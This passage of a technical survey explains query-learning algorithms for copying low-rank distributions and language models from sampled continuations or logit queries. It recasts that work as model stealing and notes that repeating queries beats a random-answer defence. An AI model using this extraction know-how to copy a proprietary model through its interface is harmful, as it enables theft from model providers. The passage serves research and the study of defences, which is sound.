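This learner stops when it finds no error in a random sample, rather than when a teacher confirms the hypothesis, as in L*. Kakade and colleagues prove that this test is enough. If the predictions are wrong for at most a fraction *p* of the random prefixes at each length, the final copy is within total variation distance 2*T*(*T* + 1)*p* of the target. The errors add up over the length of the string instead of multiplying, because the test measures them after prefixes that the target generated.

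As in spectral learning, the matrix products may include negative numbers or numbers above 1. To ensure that the copy is always a proper distribution, the learner generates one bit at a time. It computes the probability of one of the two symbols, clips it to the range from 0 to 1, and assigns the remaining probability to the other symbol.

For *T* = 20 and a distance of 0.1, *p* has to be about one in 8,400. Kakade and colleagues use a general bound for estimating frequencies, which requires a number of test strings proportional to 1/*p*², or hundreds of millions here. But the learner only needs to find one wrong prediction, so Angluin's formula for random tests applies, and tens of thousands of strings per length are enough.

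Random tests gave L* a guarantee only for the distribution that supplied the test strings. When the target is a probability distribution, it supplies the strings itself and also determines how much each error counts, so errors after prefixes it almost never generates hardly count. Suppose a model produces fair coin tosses, except that after one secret 20-bit password it produces only 1s. A copy that ignores the password is within one in a million of the model in total variation distance, yet anyone who enters the password will see the difference. This matters for language models because users write prompts that the model would be unlikely to produce by itself.

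### The relation to L* and weighted automata

The table compares the three learners:

| | L* | Weighted automata | Low-rank distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a query | yes or no | value of a string | probability of a future after a prefix |
| Prefixes | one list, with different rows | one list, with independent rows | one list per length, with independent rows |
| Suffixes | one list | one list | one list of test futures per length |
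| Reading a symbol | moves to the state with the matching row | multiplies a vector by the symbol's matrix | multiplies a vector by the matrix for the symbol and position |
| Source of counterexamples | equivalence query | equivalence query | random strings from the target |
| Effect of a counterexample | at least one new state | rank of the block rises by one | rank of one length's block rises by one |
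| Limit on counterexamples | *n* − 1 for *n* states | *r* for rank *r* | *rT* for rank *r* and length *T* |
| Final result | exact | exact | within distance *e*, with high probability |

Kakade and colleagues trace the search for representative prefixes and test futures to L*. They also call learning HMMs from conditional samples a statistical generalisation of learning DFAs from membership queries. A DFA with *n* states fits into their framework if each string consists of random symbols followed by a label for "accept" or "reject". A membership query then asks for the label after a chosen prefix, and the rank is at most *n*. They credit the matrices to Herbert Jaeger's 2000 work on observable operator models, which represent a random process with one matrix per symbol. Jaeger called the rank the "dimension" of the process.

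The paper does not draw these parallels with learning weighted automata, and it cites none of the work on learning them through queries. The overlap goes further than the proof about counterexamples. The function that gives each string of length *T* its probability and every other string 0 has a Hankel matrix that splits into separate blocks, one for each prefix length from 0 to *T*, so the matrix has rank at most *r*(*T* + 1). With exact probabilities and random tests, the older algorithm for learning weighted automata could therefore find an equivalent set of matrices from a similar number of counterexamples.

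Kakade and colleagues describe the result for exact probabilities as a warm-up. Their main result is for sampled futures, where every entry in a block is an estimate. This result also requires the distribution to have a property they call fidelity.

### Query learning and model theft

The idea that copying a secret model is a form of query learning is older than this work. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that extraction can be seen as learning with membership queries, citing Angluin's 1988 paper. They noted that extraction differs in that an attacker wants to obtain the function illicitly, and that a prediction service usually reveals more than the labels that learning theory assumes.

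The second difference can greatly change the number of queries needed. Tramèr and colleagues copied decision trees by using confidence values to recognise which leaf had produced each answer. If every leaf has its own recognisable value, the number of queries is polynomial in the number of leaves. The best label-only algorithm they knew of could need exponentially many queries for very unbalanced trees.

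*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* formalized the link. An attack succeeds if, after a limited number of queries, the attacker's copy is within a set error of the original with high probability. Any learning algorithm that makes up its own inputs and achieves this error is also an attack with the same number of queries, because the attacker can run it. One example is Kushilevitz and Mansour's algorithm for learning decision trees in which each node tests the parity of several bits.

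The same paper considers a defence in which the service randomly changes some of its answers, like the noise in noisy parity. The researchers estimated that copying most classifiers with a single flat boundary would cost $0.09 in queries to Amazon's service without the defence and $3.65 with it, which is about 40 times more but still low. If the service makes a new random choice for every query, an attacker can also repeat the query and take the majority answer, as in the solution to noisy parity.

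*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) questions how closely extraction resembles active learning in practice. If the two were similar, good results in one should carry over to the other, but papers on extraction report much better results than papers on active learning. One extraction paper claims to have copied a BERT text classifier with about 2,000 queries. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* suggests that much of this success comes from data the attackers already have, and that the reported results greatly overestimate the power of the attacks. This criticism doesn't apply to the learner for low-rank distributions, which needs no data beyond the target's answers, though its guarantee depends on the rank.

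Kakade and colleagues presented their work as a way around the hardness of learning HMMs and mentioned possible uses in training models. Liu and Moitra recast the same problem as model stealing. In their version, the target is any language model whose output distribution has low rank, and the attacker chooses prefixes and sees only the text the model generates after them.

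## What can be copied from sampled continuations or logits?

A learner that sees only sampled continuations has to estimate probabilities, so it can't act on every difference between a prediction and the truth, as it could with exact probabilities. Kakade and colleagues could copy only some low-rank distributions from sampled continuations, and Liu and Moitra later found a method that works for all low-rank distributions.

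### What goes wrong with estimates

In the noisy parity example with two bits and a label, the label after `00` is 0 with probability 0.9. A learner that samples 100 continuations of `00` might count 87 zeros the first time and 92 the next. It can't treat every such difference as a counterexample, and it can't tell whether two rows are equal or just close. The extraction methods for probabilistic networks set a tolerance for these differences, but their guarantees cover only single predictions, not whole strings.

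Nearly dependent rows also amplify sampling errors. In the two-coin process, the probability that the next toss is `a` is 0.717 after `aaa`, 0.663 after `baa` and 0.283 after `bbb`. The rank is 2, so the row of each prefix is a linear combination of the other two. With `aaa` and `baa` as the learner's representatives, the row of `bbb` is −7 times the row of `aaa` plus 8 times the row of `baa`. If the estimates for `aaa` and `baa` are wrong by 0.01 in opposite directions, a typical error with about 2,000 samples, the prediction after `bbb` is wrong by 0.15.

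The learner also computes its multipliers for each position from those for the previous one, so a proof has to show that errors add up instead of multiplying. If each step made the error 1.5 times as large, the error would grow by a factor of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, after 20 steps. To finish with an error of 0.01, the learner would have to start with an error of 0.000003, which takes nearly 30 billion samples for a probability near one half. If each step only added a fixed amount, an error of 0.0005 per step would be small enough, which takes a million samples.

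### Fidelity

Kakade and colleagues first had to make the equations for the matrices less sensitive to noise. In noisy parity with 10% noise and 20 random bits still to come before the label, each possible future has a probability below one in a million. If the learner has two representatives, one with an even number of 1s at the secret positions and one with an odd number, their table has singular values of only about 0.001 and 0.0008, which shrink further as the strings get longer.

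The remedy is to compare futures by ratios. Let *d*(*f*) be the average probability of the future *f* after the representatives. For two prefixes *h* and *h*′, the learner estimates the overlap

Σ_*f* Pr[*f*|*h*] Pr[*f*|*h*′] / *d*(*f*).

Dividing by *d*(*f*) cancels the tiny probabilities. For the two representatives, the overlaps form the matrix [[1.64, 0.36], [0.36, 1.64]], whose singular values are 2 and 1.28 no matter how many bits remain. The sum has exponentially many terms, but the learner can estimate it from sampled futures.

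This rescaling doesn't help every distribution, so Kakade and colleagues introduced a condition. A distribution has *fidelity* Δ if, for every prefix length, there are at most 1/Δ representatives for which the matrix with entries

√(Pr[*h*] Pr[*h*′]) Σ_*f* Pr[*f*|*h*] Pr[*f*|*h*′] / *d*(*f*)

has no non-zero singular value below Δ. Here *h* and *h*′ range over all prefixes of that length. In words, whenever prefixes differ in what they imply about the future, the difference must be large enough, and the prefixes common enough, for a moderate number of samples to reveal it.

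Under this condition, the learner gets within total variation distance *e* of the target in time polynomial in the rank, the length, the number of symbols, 1/*e* and 1/Δ. A random sample of prefixes is very likely to contain good representatives, so the learner doesn't need a clever search for them. But the proven sample size grows with the eighth power of 1/Δ, so halving the fidelity Δ multiplies it by 256. The learner discards the directions with small singular values, and Kakade and colleagues prove that the remaining error grows only in proportion to the length of the string.

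The high-fidelity condition covers the cases that motivated the work. For noisy parity with 10% noise, the smallest non-zero singular value in the definition is 0.64 for strings of any length, and it approaches zero only as the noise approaches 50%. HMMs that satisfy Hsu and colleagues' rank conditions also meet the condition, with a fidelity that depends on the smallest singular value of the block for pairs. So do the HMMs with more states than symbols that Sharan and colleagues showed how to learn.

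Some HMMs have exponentially small fidelity. Kakade and colleagues had no evidence that these are hard to learn from conditional samples, and they left open whether an efficient algorithm exists for every low-rank distribution. They could already find representatives in general, so the obstacle was the error analysis. They wanted to ignore directions too small to estimate, but they didn't know whether a distribution still has low rank once these are removed.

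### Representatives with bounded multipliers

Liu and Moitra answered the open question. Suppose the target is a distribution of rank *r* over strings of length *T*, with *k* possible symbols. For any *e* between 0 and 1, their algorithm returns, with probability at least 1 − *e*, a description of a distribution within total variation distance *e* of the target. The number of conditional samples and the running time are both polynomial in *r*, *k*, *T* and 1/*e*. The learner can then generate any number of strings without further queries, each in time polynomial in *r*, *k*, *T* and log(1/*e*). The theorem doesn't specify the powers in these polynomials, so it can't be used to predict how many samples or how much time it would take to copy a particular model.

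The algorithm first makes its estimates consistent. The first time it needs the next-symbol probabilities after a prefix, it estimates them from samples and stores the result for reuse. All its answers then belong to a single distribution, whose probabilities it can calculate exactly. If each next-symbol estimate is within *e*/*T* of the truth, this distribution is within *e* of the target. But it may not have low rank, so the earlier algorithm for exact probabilities may still fail on it.

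Liu and Moitra then choose representatives that form a *barycentric spanner*, a set of rows that can be combined to produce every other row, at least approximately, with multipliers no larger than a fixed bound. In the two-coin example, `aaa` and `bbb` are a good choice. The row of `baa` is 0.875 times the row of `aaa` plus 0.125 times the row of `bbb`, and the multipliers for every other prefix of three tosses are also between 0 and 1. If the estimates are off by 0.01, the predictions are then off by at most 0.01.

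A set with multipliers between −1 and 1 always exists, because the *r* rows that span the largest possible volume form one. If some other row had a multiplier of 8 on one of these rows, swapping the two would make the volume 8 times as large, so the original volume could not have been the largest. Replacing `baa` with `bbb` improves the earlier bad choice of representatives in the same way, making the area 8 times as large.

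The number of prefixes grows exponentially with length, so the learner samples polynomially many from the target and finds a spanner among them. The spanner may fail for some prefixes, but these are so improbable that they hardly affect the total variation distance. The learner also samples a limited number of futures from the average of the distributions after its prefixes, and divides each future's probability after a given prefix by its probability under this average. With *n* prefixes, no ratio can exceed *n*, so no single future can dominate the comparison.

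### Projection in relative entropy

To generate a string, the learner keeps one multiplier for each representative of the current length. It uses the multipliers to compute the next-symbol probabilities and draws a symbol from them. It then has to express the longer prefix in terms of the representatives that are one symbol longer.

Even if the multipliers in each conversion are bounded, the new multipliers can grow by a factor of about *r* at every step, because each is a sum of up to *r* products. The learner therefore needs to replace them with bounded ones that describe nearly the same distribution over futures. It does this by *projection*, looking for the combination closest to its current estimate among all those that the bound allows.

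The choice of distance turns out to be crucial. Suppose there are four possible futures and the current estimate gives each a probability of 0.25. Let the allowed combinations be all the mixtures of

*z* = (0.35, 0.15, 0.25, 0.25) and *z*′ = (0.25, 0.25, 0.35, 0.15),

and let *z* be the truth, which the learner doesn't know. If it measures distance by the sum of absolute differences, every mixture is 0.2 from the estimate. It might therefore choose *z*′, which is 0.4 from the truth, and so double its error. Doubling at each of 20 steps would multiply an error by about a million.

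Liu and Moitra use relative entropy, also called KL divergence, instead:

KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σ_*f* *p*(*f*) ln(*p*(*f*)/*q*(*f*)).

Relative entropy is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The allowed mixture with the smallest relative entropy to the estimate is (0.30, 0.20, 0.30, 0.20). The relative entropy from the true distribution to the estimate was 0.041, and to this mixture it is 0.021.

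This improvement isn't a coincidence. Let *w* be the estimate, and let *z*\* be the point that minimizes KL(*z*\*‖*w*) within a convex set, which is a set that contains every mixture of its members. Then every member *z* of the set satisfies

KL(*z*‖*z*\*) ≤ KL(*z*‖*w*).

The true distribution is in the set, up to a small error, so the projection doesn't move the learner's distribution further from the true one in relative entropy. Each step adds some error because it uses sampled futures, but it doesn't multiply the existing error.

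The learner must solve a new optimization problem for every symbol it generates. The problem is convex, so a computer can solve it efficiently. Liu and Moitra present this as a case in which extra computation during generation provably helps a model.

### Low rank in the logits

Modern language models don't meet the low-rank condition. Two unrelated openings, such as the start of a fairy tale and the start of a contract, have practically no long continuations in common. Their rows are non-zero in different columns, so neither row helps to construct the other, and each further unrelated opening raises the rank. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) looked at logits instead and found an approximately low rank in a wide range of modern models.

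A language model computes a logit for every possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Adding the same constant to every logit changes nothing, so we can shift them to have an average of zero:

*L*(*y*|*h*) = ln Pr[*y*|*h*] − the average of ln Pr[*y*′|*h*] over all tokens *y*′.

The logit matrix has a row for each prefix *h* and a column for each pair of a future *f* and a token *y*. Each entry is *L*(*y*|*hf*), the logit of *y* after the model has read *h* followed by *f*. A model has logit rank *d* if this matrix has rank at most *d*.

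The logit matrix can have much lower rank than the table of probabilities. Suppose the earlier source, which produces 20 random bits and then copies them, now copies each bit correctly with probability 99%. For prefixes of 20 bits, the table of probabilities still has rank 2²⁰. But each logit in the copied part is 2.30 for the correct bit and −2.30 for the other. It depends on only one of the 20 original bits, so the logit matrix for these prefixes has rank 20.

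A language model's logit matrices, one for each prefix length, all have rank at most *d* exactly when a simple kind of recurrent network with *d* numbers of memory can compute the model. The network holds these numbers in a vector *x*. Its logits for the next token are *Bₜx*, where *Bₜ* is a matrix for the current position. When it reads a token *y*, it replaces *x* with *Aₜ*(*y*)*x*, where *Aₜ*(*y*) is a matrix for that token and position. A weighted automaton updates its memory in the same way, but it uses a final vector where the network uses a softmax. For the copying source, *x* can hold the 20 bits as 1s and −1s.

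Golowich and colleagues also used the low rank to generate text. They found that a linear combination of a model's outputs on unrelated or even nonsensical prompts can produce a response to a target prompt.

### Learning from logit queries

*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) gives an algorithm for learning models with this structure. The learner queries a *logit oracle*, which returns the logits of all possible next tokens after any prefix the learner chooses. It needs these queries because a model of logit rank 2 can already express noisy parity, so random samples are not enough. Many commercial interfaces offer such access.

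Liu and Moitra's method doesn't carry over, for two reasons. Relative entropy is convex in the probabilities but not in the logits, so the projection may no longer be efficient. Sampled futures can also miss important information. Suppose the tokens `a` and `b` have logits 40 and 0 after one prefix, and 40 and 20 after another. In both cases practically every sample is `a`. But a linear combination might divide these logits by 40, which gives `b` a probability of 27% in the first case and 38% in the second.

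The learner instead adds futures to its tests when it discovers that it needs them:

1. For each position, start with a small list of test futures.
2. Sample prefixes from the model and choose a barycentric spanner for their logits on the test futures.
3. Draw new strings from the model. For each one, find multipliers between −2 and 2 that express its prefixes in terms of the representatives and agree with one another from step to step.
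4. Use these multipliers to predict logits for futures outside the lists. If a prediction is off by more than a set tolerance, add that future to the list for its position and return to step 2.
5. If all the predictions are accurate enough, stop.

Step 3 is a linear program, a problem with linear equations and limits that a computer can solve efficiently. Golowich and colleagues solve for the multipliers at all positions together, which prevents the growth caused by computing each set from the previous one. Because the representatives form a spanner, a solution exists for nearly every string the model generates.

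A failed prediction in step 4 acts as a counterexample does in L*. With exact values, each failure would add a dimension to the space the learner has covered, and there are only *d* dimensions. With a tolerance, the learner may need to test a similar direction more than once, but the number of failures per position is still at most about *d*, up to logarithmic factors.

When the logits fit a matrix of rank *d* closely enough, the number of queries for a vocabulary of *V* tokens is at most of the order of

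*T*¹³ *d*⁴ *V* / *e*⁴,

again up to logarithmic factors. For strings of 20 tokens, rank 10, a vocabulary of 50,000 and a distance of 0.1, this comes to about 4 × 10²⁹. That is far below the 10⁹⁴ possible strings, but no one could make so many queries. It is an upper bound, and the algorithm may need far fewer in practice.

The copy consists of the stored logits and test futures, not one of the simple recurrent networks, and it has to solve a linear program for every token it generates.

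### Tests on OLMo2-1b and TinyStories-8M

A real model has low logit rank only approximately, so it matters which strings the learner queries. Golowich and colleagues point out that Liu and Moitra's algorithm may query strings that the target almost never produces, where an approximation that is good on typical text could be useless. Every query of the new algorithm consists of two pieces of text that the model generated, with one arbitrary token after each, so the approximation only has to be good on average over strings of this form.

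Golowich and colleagues checked this assumption on OLMo2-1b, an open language model with about a billion parameters. They generated 4,000 prefixes and 4,000 futures of 1 to 20 tokens and computed the logit matrix. They approximated it with matrices of ranks between 5 and 500 and measured the average absolute error. The error hardly changed when they used only a half or a quarter of the entries. This suggests that it would also stay low on the full matrix, which is far too large to compute. They didn't run the learning algorithm on OLMo2-1b.

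A simplified version of the algorithm was run on TinyStories-8M, a much smaller model that writes children's stories. The copy had rank 4,000, and from the prompt "Once upon a time" it produced a story about a baby bear that includes the sentence "He was very upset, but he still soundly looked down the newspaper". The text is mostly grammatical but doesn't make sense. A readable sample shows that the copy has learned something about English, but it doesn't measure how close the copy's distribution is to the original's.

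The theorem requires the approximation error at rank *d* to be at most 1/*d*^*C* for some sufficiently large constant *C*. The error measured in OLMo2-1b falls much more slowly, roughly as 1/*d*^0.1. Going from rank 5 to rank 500 reduces it by only 37%, and halving it takes about 1,000 times the rank.

Raising the rank therefore doesn't make the theorem apply to the model. Even when a low-rank matrix fits the logits almost exactly, the error the proof tolerates shrinks with the rank *d* in proportion to 1/*d*^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors. Multiplying the rank by 100 makes the requirement 1,000 times as strict, while the measured error falls only by a factor of 1.6. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge this gap and regard their result as a starting point. They note that some of the strictness is unavoidable but are unsure about the rest.
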